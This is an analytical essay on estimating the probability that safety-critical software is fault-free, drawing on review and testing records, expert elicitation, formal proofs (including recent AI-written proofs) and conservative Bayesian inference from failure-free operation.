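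The number of faults found would hardly show that one process is worse than the other. On average, the better process finds 19.9 of the 20 faults and the worse one finds 19. Similarly, when Bloomfield and Guerra varied the effectiveness of all the checks in their model, the number of faults that reached the customer changed a great deal, but the total detected barely changed.

"Probability of Perfection" uses the records of a company that builds safety-critical systems. For a small project of about 1,500 lines, it divides the number of faults found at each stage by the number found at that stage or later. This overstates a check's effectiveness, because the total leaves out faults that were never found. The table lists these upper bounds alongside figures from other industrial projects and experiments.

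| Check | Most that the project's checks can have detected | Industry figures |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 50–85% | 70–85% |
| Code and design review | 29–32% | 40–90% |
| Testing | 37–48% | 60–90% |
| Static analysis | 60–77% | 76–86% |

The last three rows matter for a fault in the code. Assuming independence, the checks together miss about 1 fault in 17 at the low end of each industry range and about 1 in 700 at the high end. Starting from 20 faults, Pp would be 0.32 at the low end and 0.97 at the high end. With the project's own best figures, it would be at most 0.20. The table's percentages cover faults of all kinds, and reviewers may be better at catching dangerous ones, but an assessor could use such a wide range to support almost any conclusion they wanted.

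The method predicted fault counts fairly well. Rates from the small project implied that a second one would go into service with about four faults, with a 50% chance of between two and seven, and users found five. An average of four faults would put the probability of perfection at only 0.02 if every fault counted against it. If 1% of the faults were dangerous, *N* would be 0.04 and Pp 0.96, and if a quarter were, Pp would be 0.37. German's figure of 1% was low partly because the analysts counted spelling mistakes, so it may not apply here.

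The Poisson assumption matters less than one might expect, because under any distribution the chance that at least one fault remains cannot exceed the expected number remaining. If *N* is 0.1, then Pp is at least 0.90 even if faults come in clusters. The main difficulty is estimating *N*. Bloomfield and Guerra warn that a novel problem or a project under stress could produce more faults and worse reviews at the same time. Suppose one project in ten is troubled in this way, with 60 faults and a miss rate of 1 in 20, while the other nine each have 20 faults and a miss rate of 1 in 200. The troubled project has a Pp of 0.05. An assessor who can't tell which kind of project this is should put Pp at 0.82, and improving the nine good projects could never raise it much above 0.90.

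Bloomfield and Guerra also predicted that most faults reaching the field would come from the requirements, because the checks on requirements were about ten times less effective than the checks on design and code. More code analysis would do little to reduce these faults.

### Learning from earlier products

Manufacturers often argue that a new system deserves trust because they built similar ones in the same way and those have never failed. If an assessor started by treating every possible share of perfect products as equally likely, and could then know that all *k* earlier products were perfect, the probability that the next one is perfect would be (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). For ten products, this is about 0.92.

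But an earlier product may contain a fault that its users never triggered. Zhao therefore describes a development process by two unknown quantities. One, θ, is the share of its products that are perfect. The other, *R*, is the share that are imperfect but would get through *n* demands without failing. The probability that *k* products all get through *n* demands is then

(θ + *R*)^*k*

Only the sum appears in this formula. A clean record is evidence that the process rarely produces unreliable software, but it cannot distinguish perfect products from very reliable ones. The assessor needs some other reason to think that *R* is small.

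In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, because asking for a full probability distribution over θ and *R* would be unrealistic. The calculation then uses the prior distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. Zhao first worked through a simplified case in which all imperfect products have the same known pfd. The assessor starts with 5% doubt that θ is at least 0.9 and 90% confidence that it is at least 0.99. The table shows how much of the 5% doubt remains after a record without failures.

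| Earlier products | Demands on each | pfd of an imperfect product | Remaining doubt that θ ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻³ | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 10⁻³ | 0.05% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.0% |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.3% |

If a typical fault would cause a failure within 10,000 demands, a hundred times more use of the same ten products adds nothing, but forty more products with clean records reduce the doubt about fortyfold. Ten clean records have almost no effect when faults cause failures so rarely that most imperfect products would complete 10,000 demands without failing. The assessor in this example was also very confident to begin with.

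In practice, nobody knows the pfd of the imperfect products. Zhao dropped the assumption that it is known and asked the assessor for only one statement about θ and one about *R*. Ten products without a failure then raised the assessor's doubt that θ was at least 0.9 from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the least favourable prior allows for a process that makes slightly fewer than 90% of its products perfect and all the rest highly reliable. None of its products fail in the record, so a clean record is more likely under this process than under any other the prior allows, and each success makes it more credible.

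Zhao's remedy was to have the assessor state a second belief about θ and a firm upper limit on *R*. With a limit of 6%, ten clean products reduce the doubt from 5% to 3.5%, and fifty reduce it to 0.8%. With a limit of 0.95%, fifty products reduce it to 0.05%. But if the limit is just under 10%, ten clean products still raise the doubt slightly, to 5.2%.

A regulator and a plant operator could negotiate over these numbers. In one of Zhao's examples, the operator begins with 5% doubt and the regulator with 10%, and both see the same fifty clean products. The operator is sure that *R* is below 0.91% and ends with 0.05% doubt. The regulator will only rule out values above 9.8% and ends with 11%. Nearly all of the gap comes from their views on how often this process produces software that is reliable but imperfect, which is about the hardest part of the model to find evidence for. Zhao and colleagues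 published the method separately as *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*.

The method also depends on which products count as similar. The model requires each product to be an independent draw from the same population. Zhao suggests looking for the same methods, tools and design principles in the main activities, and for conformance to the same standards. The products needn't be identical, since the model allows for variation, but the assessor has to justify the grouping informally. Conformance to the same standard is weak evidence by itself. Several participants in the 2014 workshop thought that the best teams would still build safe software without the standards. If so, a good record is evidence about the team, and a newcomer can't rely on it just because they use the same standard.

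Few products meet strict criteria, and Zhao doubted that many companies could show close to fifty. The calculation also assumes that every product has faced the same number of demands. Counting several uses of one product might ease the shortage. Some reactor shutdown systems also protect chemical plants and other dangerous processes, so each kind of installation could count as a separate case if the shutdown function is simple enough for the environments to be comparable.

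### Asking the people who certify

Certifiers have seen many systems and may know things that no database records. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini wanted to ask them how many of 100 systems that had met a certain group of DO-178C's objectives might ever fail because of the kind of fault those objectives address. People tend to find it easier to imagine a hundred systems than to state a probability.

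The answers still have to be combined. Suppose the standard had ten such groups and a certifier answered "one" each time. At most ten of the 100 systems could then fail, so Pp would be at least 0.90, whether or not the groups are independent. If the certifier answered "five" each time, the lower bound would be only 0.50. A useful figure for the whole standard therefore depends on people being able to tell one in a hundred from five in a hundred, for events that most of them have never seen.

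In their 2014 proposal, Rushby and colleagues planned to check such answers against a count of systems that had been in use and had never shown failures of this kind. They would combine the results into a probability of perfection for DO-178C as a whole and see whether it was high enough to support the growth of a real fleet. Then they would show certifiers the model with the numbers filled in and ask whether it described their own reasoning. Rushby and colleagues conceded that the answers and the count had different weaknesses. The count, for instance, has the problem that Zhao tried to solve.

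Rushby and colleagues' page for the paper lists no experimental results, and no report of the experiments seems to have appeared elsewhere. In the nearest equivalents, from the nuclear industry, experts estimate numbers of defects instead of the share of systems that are perfect. Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues (1998) had already elicited from an expert a large table of probabilities about how well a design process performs, and found that this raised difficult questions about how to elicit so many numbers.

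The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsored a larger attempt. *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) describes a network of probabilities that connects the quality of work in each development phase to the defects introduced and removed there, and finally to a failure probability. It is in effect a barrier model whose numbers come largely from three rounds of expert elicitation. The researchers applied the network to a control system at a test reactor in Idaho and to a prototype Korean protection system. They cautioned that, for lack of data, the results did not necessarily represent the actual quality of either system. Idaho National Laboratory's BAHAMAS tool similarly traces software failures back to human errors in development, without relying on test data.

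*Bayesian Belief Network Model Quantification Using Distribution-Based Node Probability and Experienced Data* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports expert estimates that differed widely. The experts estimated what share of newly introduced defects a team would detect in the requirements phase of a simple system, given checking of medium quality. One expert's middle estimate was 68%, with a range from 47% to 89%. Another's was 87%, with a range from 82% to 92%. If three independent checks each detected 68% of faults, a project that began with 20 dangerous faults would have a Pp of 0.52. If each detected 87%, Pp would be 0.96.

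Lee and colleagues merged the answers into one distribution and updated it with handbook data on American software projects and test results from the two nuclear systems. This is a sensible way to represent disagreement, but it doesn't establish that the experts are right on average. Establishing that would require measuring their calibration, meaning whether about 90% of the claims they hold with 90% confidence turn out to be true. Probabilities of perfection are hard to score in this way because no finite period of good service proves a system perfect, although a single failure can prove it imperfect. It could therefore take longer than the rest of a certifier's career to find out whether their estimate was any good.

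Predictions about smaller questions would be easier to score. Graydon and Holloway mention experiments in which researchers plant defects in code and count how many the inspectors find. Certifiers could predict the results of such experiments. Accurate predictions would show some skill at judging reviews, though perhaps not at judging faults that nobody would think of planting. In the meantime, as Graydon and Holloway remark about surveys, people's beliefs about MC/DC may differ from what it achieves.

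### Does a good process tell us about this program?

Fusani and Lami (2014), in *On the efficacy of safety-related software standards*, drew on years of assessing companies to argue that conformance to a standard does not by itself make a product fit for safe use. The standards mostly prescribe processes, and nobody has established a measurable relationship between the quality of a process and the quality of its product. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a textbook chapter, also complains that the requirements concern how people develop the software, when we care about the software itself. Even if better processes reliably produced better software on average, that may not hold for the particular program a regulator has to approve.

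Good evidence supports this objection. Bloomfield and Guerra found that one company's process produced very uneven results. In the small project, the developers completed the whole cycle twice, finding 2.4 faults per hundred lines the first time and 3.1 the second. In the larger project, the figure was 0.5. Practice can also differ from the documented process. Fusani and Lami met engineers who wrote the required documents late, to show to inspectors, instead of using them to do the job. Bloomfield and Guerra had to reconstruct the actual process from document dates and conversations with the team.

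The reply is that the process average is only where the assessment starts. Much of what DO-178C calls for yields evidence about this particular program, because the reviewers read its code and the coverage tool measures its tests. Suppose that Pp stands at 0.9 and that an additional analysis would expose a fault in 80% of imperfect programs, never raises a false alarm, and finds nothing in this one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of perfection rises to

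0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.98

If the analysis tends to miss the same faults as the earlier checks, and would expose only 20% of the imperfect programs that passed them, the same clean result raises the probability of perfection only to 0.92. An assessor who wants more confidence in a program than the process average supports therefore gains most from a check that works differently from those the developers have already used, especially one that does not assume the written requirements are correct.

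## Evidence from mathematical proof

Formal verification extends the analysis of software to mathematical proof. Engineers write a formal specification, which describes what the software must do, and a separate description of how it works, both in a language with exact rules of logic. They then prove that software that works as described always meets the specification. A computer program generates the proof or checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on a person's ability to follow a long argument.

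Take again the airliner whose software should allow reverse thrust only in certain conditions. Its specification might be

reverse thrust allowed ⇒ weight on wheels and (wheels spinning or altitude below ten feet)

where the arrow means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true as well. Four tests were enough for full MC/DC coverage of this decision. A proof would rule out any sequence of sensor readings, however long, that leads the program to break the rule.

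An assessor learns little from the label "formally verified" without further detail. Rushby explained in 2009 that the description of the software may be an abstract design, a detailed model or the code that runs. The property proved may be as modest as the absence of run-time errors or as ambitious as agreement with a detailed set of requirements. Littlewood and Rushby count a proof as one ground for a low probability of imperfection, alongside a test record without failures and high confidence that the specification captures the critical properties.

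### Why a valid proof is not perfection

A machine-checked proof establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises may be false. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases*, Rushby (2013) mentions having verified Anselm's ontological argument, a medieval argument for the existence of God, with the theorem prover PVS. The verification doesn't help someone who doubts Anselm's premises. For software, the premises are the models of the program, the computer and the surroundings. Engineers traditionally ask whether they built the system right and whether they built the right system. Rushby adapts these questions to formal verification as "Did I truly prove the theorems?", which is the only one tools can settle, and "Did I prove the right theorems?"

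In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping objection, that no proof could guarantee that a running system will work. He argued that a proof concerns an abstract object, such as a program with a mathematically defined meaning, whereas the computer on an aircraft is a physical machine, and we can learn how it behaves only from experience.

Rushby reported that most people in formal verification were unmoved by Fetzer's argument, because they already knew about the hazards Fetzer described. Rushby instead proposed that each hazard should lower the assessed probability of perfection. Engineers can then reduce the hazards to a level that suits the risk people accept for the system, rather than ignore them or make heroic efforts to eliminate them.

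This reply concedes Fetzer's main point, that a proof concerns abstractions and so can't justify certainty about a machine. But an assessor who puts the probability of perfection at 0.99 isn't claiming certainty. The reply does require someone to estimate how large each doubt should be.

### Rushby's hazards and their remedies

Rushby first considered the possibility that the requirements are wrong. Suppose an airliner touches down so lightly on a wet runway that its sensors register no weight. Software that satisfies the specification above will refuse the reverse thrust that the pilots need. Rushby thought that mistakes of this kind cause most failures of safety-critical systems, but left them out of the calculation because the software under consideration was a small monitor or backup. Its requirements come directly from the safety case, so a mistake in them would discredit the certification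 of the whole system. It is reasonable to treat these mistakes separately, but an assessor who uses Rushby's figures for a probability of perfection has to allow for them as well.

A specification may also contradict itself. An engineer might state in one place that the altitude reading is never negative, and in another that a failed altimeter gives a reading of −1. Anything follows logically from a contradiction, including the conclusion that the program is safe. Engineers can prevent this by building the specification entirely from definitions and using a tool to check that each one makes sense, because definitions that pass this check cannot introduce a contradiction. Assumptions about the outside world are easier to state as axioms, which the tool accepts without proof. Engineers can show that the axioms are consistent by constructing an example in which they are all true. Rushby considered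 these methods good enough to eliminate the hazard.

A consistent specification can still fail to express what its writers meant. The reverse-thrust rule has this flaw, since a program that never allows reverse thrust satisfies it. Rushby's remedy is to "challenge" the specification by trying to prove statements that should follow from it. An engineer might try to prove that the software allows reverse thrust when the aircraft is on the ground with its wheels spinning. The proof would fail, and the counterexample would reveal the omission. Engineers can also run some specifications like programs to see how they behave.

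Rushby said that a specification nobody has analysed with a tool is like a program nobody has run. Researchers applied tools to a number of such specifications, some from industry, and found flaws in most. PVS can list every axiom and definition that a proof depends on, so reviewers know which ones to examine. A mistake in the others does not affect the proof. Other people had found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, but none invalidated a theorem.

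Even with a good specification, a proof may apply to something other than the running code. Engineers may have verified a design and then translated it into C by hand, or the proof may treat square roots as exact while the computer rounds them. When a project uses several tools, they may interpret the same notation differently, and each may leave out a property that its users assume another tool has covered. Ideally, engineers would also verify the compiler, operating system and hardware. Where they can't, Rushby recommended verifying as much as is practical and then testing thoroughly on the real computer, using tests that a tool generates from the most detailed specification. Any failure in these tests would call the whole assurance into question.

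Finally, the proof tool may have a bug that lets it accept a false theorem. Non-specialists tend to worry about this most, because theorem provers are often far more complicated than the programs they verify. Many provers reduce every step to a few basic rules, which a small core program, or kernel, applies, so only the kernel has to be right. The kernel of one prover, HOL Light, has about 400 lines. By a theorem of Gödel's, a sound prover can't prove its own soundness, but a strengthened version of HOL Light has proved the kernel sound. Other provers write a log of each proof for an independent checker.

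Based on personal experience, Rushby ranked wrong formalization as the greatest concern after requirements, followed by gaps and then, much lower, unsound tools. All the major provers had had flaws, but Rushby knew of no false theorem that had come into wider use.

### A budget of about one in ten thousand

Rushby then quantified these doubts for a backup channel that needs a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. Rushby thought an assessor could assign a probability on the order of 10⁻⁴ to a mistake in the formalization, after careful enough challenges. Testing and other scrutiny could support a similar figure for gaps. With a verified kernel or several different checkers, the probability of an error in the tool could be 10⁻⁵ or less.

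The probability that at least one of the three has gone wrong is at most their sum, whether or not they are independent:

10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵ = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴

The total is about twice Rushby's target. To meet it, the figures for formalization and gaps would each have to fall to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. But a factor of two hardly matters here, because the figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

The lack of measurements behind these figures is a bigger problem. A figure of 10⁻⁴ for formalization means that if engineers challenged 10,000 specifications with this much care, about one would still contain a dangerous mistake. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free tests, 99% confidence in this rate would require about 46,000 specifications, all known to be free of such mistakes, and nobody has a record close to that. Rushby called the figures subjective and left it open whether anyone could credibly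 claim 10⁻⁶, which some single-channel systems might need.

Doubt about the requirements could also be much larger than the whole budget. If an assessor sees a 1% chance that the requirements are dangerously wrong, the total doubt is about 1.02%, and the three hazards in the budget account for only a fiftieth of it. Better proofs could then raise the probability of perfection very little.

### Where the faults in verified software lay

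CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported testing commercial and open-source compilers with randomly generated programs. Every compiler they tried, including CompCert, sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert's faults were in parts that its proof did not cover. Its verified optimizing stages had none of the kinds of fault they found in those stages of other compilers.

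In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them in agreement when messages go missing or machines crash. Over more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs by reading code, running tests, deliberately disturbing the network and file system, and checking whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

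| Where the fault lies | Rushby's allowance | Bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 10⁻⁴ | 2 |
| Gap between verified and running code | 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| Verification tools | 10⁻⁵ | 3 |
| Verified protocols | none | 0 |

Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server was written as if a single call to the operating system would always deliver a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part had arrived. Chapar used a verified algorithm that needs a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could permanently hide an update from clients, and a duplicate could overwrite newer data with older data. In another case, a client could insert extra commands into a request, and the server then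 returned wrong values for later requests.

One of the two specification bugs was a missing guarantee that IronFleet would carry out each request exactly once. Two of the tool bugs were more alarming, because they could cause the verification framework to accept incorrect programs. Both were in the software around the prover. Fonseca and colleagues had excluded the prover's core from the study, so their results don't contradict Rushby's low ranking of unsound kernels. But an assessor has to consider everything that contributes to the message "verified".

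Whether Rushby ranked gaps too low depends on how one classifies the shim bugs. In each case the verified code relied on an assumption about the shim that the shim didn't satisfy. One could count the false belief that the network was reliable as a wrongly formalized assumption, which Rushby ranked first. Either way, the faults were concentrated where verified and unverified parts meet. These interfaces typically have only a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines.

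The absence of bugs in the verified protocols is good evidence that proof works within its scope. Fonseca and colleagues searched specifically for protocol bugs and confirmed that even mature unverified systems have many. Still, Verdi and Chapar had faults that crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. If each of the three systems had had an independent 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ chance of being faulty, the odds against finding at least two faulty ones would have been more than seven million to one. These prototypes were larger than the monitors Rushby had in mind and had not received the thorough final testing he called for. The researchers' testing tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. An allowance of 10⁻⁴ for gaps would therefore have to be justified by testing the interfaces, since the proof provides no support for it.

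No comparable search for faults seems to have appeared for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that is probably the best-known verified program. More recent cases show the same kinds of gap. Verdi implements the Raft protocol, which has a formal specification, and many companies have written their own unverified implementations. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the software-testing company Antithesis, describes faults in such programs and attributes them to the step from specification to production code, where programmers add their own assumptions. Antithesis still expects that there would have been many times more bugs without the specification.

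The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the assumptions behind the proofs about SP1, a virtual machine. Some are standard, such as the correctness of the kernel of Lean, the proof tool. Others are specific to SP1. The proofs cover separate components, and SP1's developers assumed that memory is consistent, that certain lookup tables have the right contents, and that the mechanism binding the results together is correct. A review like this is more useful to an assessor than the word "verified" because it lists the doubts whose probability the assessor needs to estimate.

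### What AI has changed

Until recently, proof was too expensive for most projects. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 435 lines of C per person-year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

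In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because if a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Earlier, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* had found that Anthropic's coding agent could complete many difficult steps by itself but still needed an expert to manage the project. Agents have improved quickly since then. In *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, the blockchain company Category Labs describes a proof that every transaction its design accepts can pay its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, and the company's engineers now say they would not be surprised if agents could do more than 95% of that work.

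In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, announced a far larger project, described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The AI model Claude proved properties of 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing (running a program on vast numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes). The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), which is 900 times the length of seL4's.

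The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) establish a narrow property of 239 small, single-threaded test programs, each of which feeds an input to part of a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The result applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

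Within those limits, a proof covers far more than fuzzing could. Inputs of just eight bytes number about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and a fuzzer running a million tests a second would need over half a million years to try them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news article, reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which reads XML files. For one component, the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format, Claude also proved a stronger property, that it conforms to the published standard.

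The project reduces two of Rushby's hazards. First, Claude worked on the compiled code, so the compiler could not have introduced a bug after the proof. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) gives the same reason for verifying a complete Linux program for x86, a processor family much more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Second, the specifications came from existing fuzz tests, and "the program does not crash" is hard to formalize incorrectly. The models of the processor and operating system still have to be accurate.

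Unsound tools may deserve more attention than Rushby gave them. Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so trust in it depends on the checker. The reassuring record Rushby cites came from people trying to prove things they believed. An AI system that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted is more likely than they were to hit a bug in the checker, which strengthens the case for using a second, independent checker.

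Formalization is now the main difficulty. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer used a Claude model to formalize a software package and obtained 16 sets of corrections from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news, but point out that such a run does not show whether the code is correct. A checked proof applies only to the formal model and specification it uses.

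Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that a team of agents completed a machine-checked proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks. A separate program then confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the one in Mathlib, the standard mathematical library for Lean. Most software can't be checked this way because there is no agreed statement of what it should do.

### What a no-crash proof adds to a probability of perfection

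If an assessor defines failure as a crash or memory error in one of the 239 test programs on an input under 64 MB, the proof removes almost all doubt except about the models and the checker. A safety case usually needs a broader claim, such as that the software never gives a dangerously wrong answer. Rushby warned that deliberately incomplete methods, such as static analysis, may contribute very little to a probability of perfection. A no-crash proof likewise may contribute very little when the claim is this broad.

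As with any additional check, how much a successful proof raises Pp depends on the share of imperfect programs the attempt would have exposed. If 30% of imperfect programs contain a fault that would have blocked a no-crash proof, a proof that succeeds on the first attempt raises Pp from 0.9 to about 0.93. If attempting to prove all the safety properties would have exposed 95% of imperfect programs, success on the first attempt would raise Pp from 0.9 to 0.99.

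The calculation changes if the proof attempt first uncovers bugs that need fixing. The assessor then knows that earlier checks missed real faults, and may give the corrected program a starting value of only 0.7. A successful no-crash proof would raise its Pp to 0.77. The assessor would still be less confident than before the attempt, even though the program has improved.

Faults that don't cause crashes are also hard to find by other automatic means. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. For example, the program that always blocks reverse thrust would never crash.

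The proofs also concern versions compiled for RISC-V processors, whereas most phones and servers run code compiled for ARM or x86. The C language leaves the effect of some operations undefined, so a fault in the source code may be harmless in one compiled version and cause a crash in another. An assessor would need either a proof for the version in service or a reason to think the difference doesn't matter.

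For safety-critical software, the more valuable use of easily produced proofs is to verify that the deployed code has the properties identified in the hazard analysis. Engineers would still have to write and challenge the specification separately from the program. If one AI model misreads a requirement and writes both the code and the specification from that misreading, the proof will succeed despite the fault.

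## Evidence from failure-free testing and operation

Tests with demands drawn from real use check the requirements and the code together, so they can expose faults that scrutiny misses. For example, a few realistic landings might reveal that an aircraft's reverse-thrust software doesn't work after a light touchdown on a wet runway, even if it meets its specification. An assessor who has already estimated the software's probability of perfection also needs to know how much a run without failures should change that estimate.

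### Updating on a run without failures

Suppose the software has handled *n* demands without failing, and the assessor wants the chance that it will handle another *m*. Perfect software was bound to pass the first *n*, while faulty software with a pfd of *q* had a chance of (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The assessor's prior has a lump of probability, Pp, at a pfd of exactly zero. The remaining 1 − Pp has to be spread over the possible positive values of *q*. If E stands for the average over that spread, Bayes' rule gives

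P(no failure in the next *m* demands) = [Pp + (1 − Pp) × E(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [Pp + (1 − Pp) × E(1 − *q*)ⁿ]

The top of the fraction is the chance of surviving all *n* + *m* demands, and the bottom is the chance of surviving the first *n*.

Choosing the spread is the hard part. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software has worked on comparatively few products, hardly any of them with a pfd close to 1, and never learns the true pfd of the reliable ones. Nobody has systematically collected figures for similar software either. Assessors are therefore tempted to choose a spread because it is mathematically convenient or seems to express ignorance.

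The usual choice is the uniform distribution, under which every pfd between 0 and 1 is equally likely. It looks very cautious before testing, when an assessor with a Pp of 0.5 puts the chance of failure on the first demand at 25%, because the average pfd of faulty software is then one half. But after 1,000 demands without failure, the same assessor will put the chance of any failure in the next 1,000 at only 1 in 2,000.

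This happens because 99.9% of the uniform distribution lies above a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Adopting it means claiming near-certainty that a fault, if there is one, would cause failures at least that often, so 1,000 demands without failure look like very strong evidence that there is no fault. Assuming such high failure rates is pessimistic about the software, but it greatly overstates how much testing can reveal.

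### The least favourable prior

Strigini and Povyakalo looked for the spread that gives the lowest chance of surviving the next *m* demands, among all those consistent with the stated Pp. This is the simplest form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), since Pp is the only belief the assessor has to state.

They first showed that the worst spread puts all the probability on a single value of *q*. Any spread can be replaced with one value of *q*, chosen so that faulty software has the same chance of passing the first *n* demands. This leaves the denominator of the fraction unchanged. If *y* = (1 − *q*)ⁿ is the chance that faulty software passes the first *n* demands, then its chance of passing all *n* + *m*, which appears in the numerator, is *y* raised to the power 1 + *m*/*n*. That function is convex, so its average over a spread is at least its value at the average *y*. The replacement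 can therefore lower the predicted survival but can't raise it.

The pfd that gives the lowest chance of surviving future demands is an intermediate one. Suppose that Pp is 0.9 and that *n* and *m* are both 1,000. If faulty software would fail once in 100 demands, it would almost certainly have failed already, so the chance of surviving the next 1,000 is 0.999995. If it would fail once in 100,000 demands, the fault would probably have gone undetected but is unlikely to cause a failure in the next 1,000, and the chance is 0.999. The minimum, 0.974, comes at a pfd of about 7 in 10,000, which would give faulty software roughly an even chance of passing the first 1,000 demands.

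When the future is as long as the past, the fraction becomes (Pp + (1 − Pp)*y*²) / (Pp + (1 − Pp)*y*). A little calculus shows that its lowest value is

2√Pp / (1 + √Pp)

For other lengths, the result depends only on the ratio of future to past demands, and an assessor can calculate it numerically. The table gives the worst-case chance of no failure.

| Pp before the run | Future as long as the past | Ten times as long | A hundred times as long |
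|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.974 | 0.927 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.953 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

For the same 1,000 past and 1,000 future demands, the assessor with a Pp of 0.5 and a uniform spread puts the chance of failure at 0.0005. The worst case is 0.17, more than 300 times as high. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that someone with strong reasons for a particular spread should use it. The worst case then shows how much of the prediction depends on believing in that spread.

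CBI is most useful when testers can run many more demands than the system will ever face. The reactor protection system, for example, faces 60 demands in its lifetime. After 600 failure-free tests, the chance of a lifetime without failure is at least 0.996 if Pp is 0.9, and at least 0.974 if Pp is 0.5. An assessor who relied on testing alone would need about 2,600 tests to be 99% confident of a 90% chance of a lifetime without failure.

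### How much of the confidence comes from the tests

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rule of thumb for long-lived systems. If assessors are 95% confident that scrutiny has left the software free of faults, and it then runs for *n* hours without a failure, they can conclude that it is likely to run for another 10*n* hours without one.

According to the table, "likely" means a probability of at least 0.964. But the assessor's 95% confidence in perfection already implied at least a 0.95 probability of failure-free operation before any testing, over 10*n* hours or any other period. The tests reduced the worst-case chance of failure from 5% to 3.6%, so most of the confidence comes from the prior.

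The factor of ten also depends on how much confidence the assessor needs. With the same Pp of 0.95, an assessor who needs only 95% confidence can look ahead forever, while one who needs 99% can look ahead only about 0.7*n*. The rule does not mean that scrutiny makes each hour of testing count as ten, though the tests could not have produced this confidence by themselves. Without the lump of probability at zero, Littlewood and Strigini's observer gave only one chance in eleven of surviving a period ten times as long as the test.

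Testing contributes much more than scrutiny to safety in the near future, while scrutiny mainly supports the long-term prediction. With a Pp of 0.95 alone, the chance of failure in the first hour could be as high as 5%. After 10,000 hours without failure, the worst-case chance of failure in the next hour falls to about 2 in a million.

An assessor who can defend more beliefs can make a less pessimistic prediction. Salako and Muhammad solved the general problem, in which the assessor divides the possible pfds into ranges and states a probability for each. The prior that gives the most pessimistic prediction after a failure-free run places each range's probability at a single point, as close to the same critical value as the range allows. With more and narrower ranges, the prediction approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

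For example, suppose the assessor splits the 10% doubt about perfection into 9% for a pfd above zero but no higher than one in a million, and 1% for anything worse. After 1,000 demands without failure, this split raises the worst-case probability of surviving the next 10,000 from 0.927 to 0.992. The extra belief raises that probability far more here than extra testing could, so it needs its own evidence.

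Strigini (2025) suggested in workshop slides searching existing safety analyses for evidence, since they often contain unused material that could support a "backup claim", one that would hold even if the main claim failed.

### Does a clean record make perfection more likely?

The least favourable prior is the worst one for predicting survival, and Strigini and Povyakalo warn against using it to support any other claim. Their warning covers the updated probability of perfection from the same calculation, which is 0.96 for an initial Pp of 0.95 and a future ten times as long as the past. Salako and Muhammad give the same warning when they call the conservatism of CBI "relative, not absolute".

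The worst possibility for a claim about perfection is a fault that would almost never cause a failure in *n* demands. A failure-free run of any length would then leave Pp at 0.95. To learn about perfection from operation, an assessor must make some assumption about how often a fault would cause failures.

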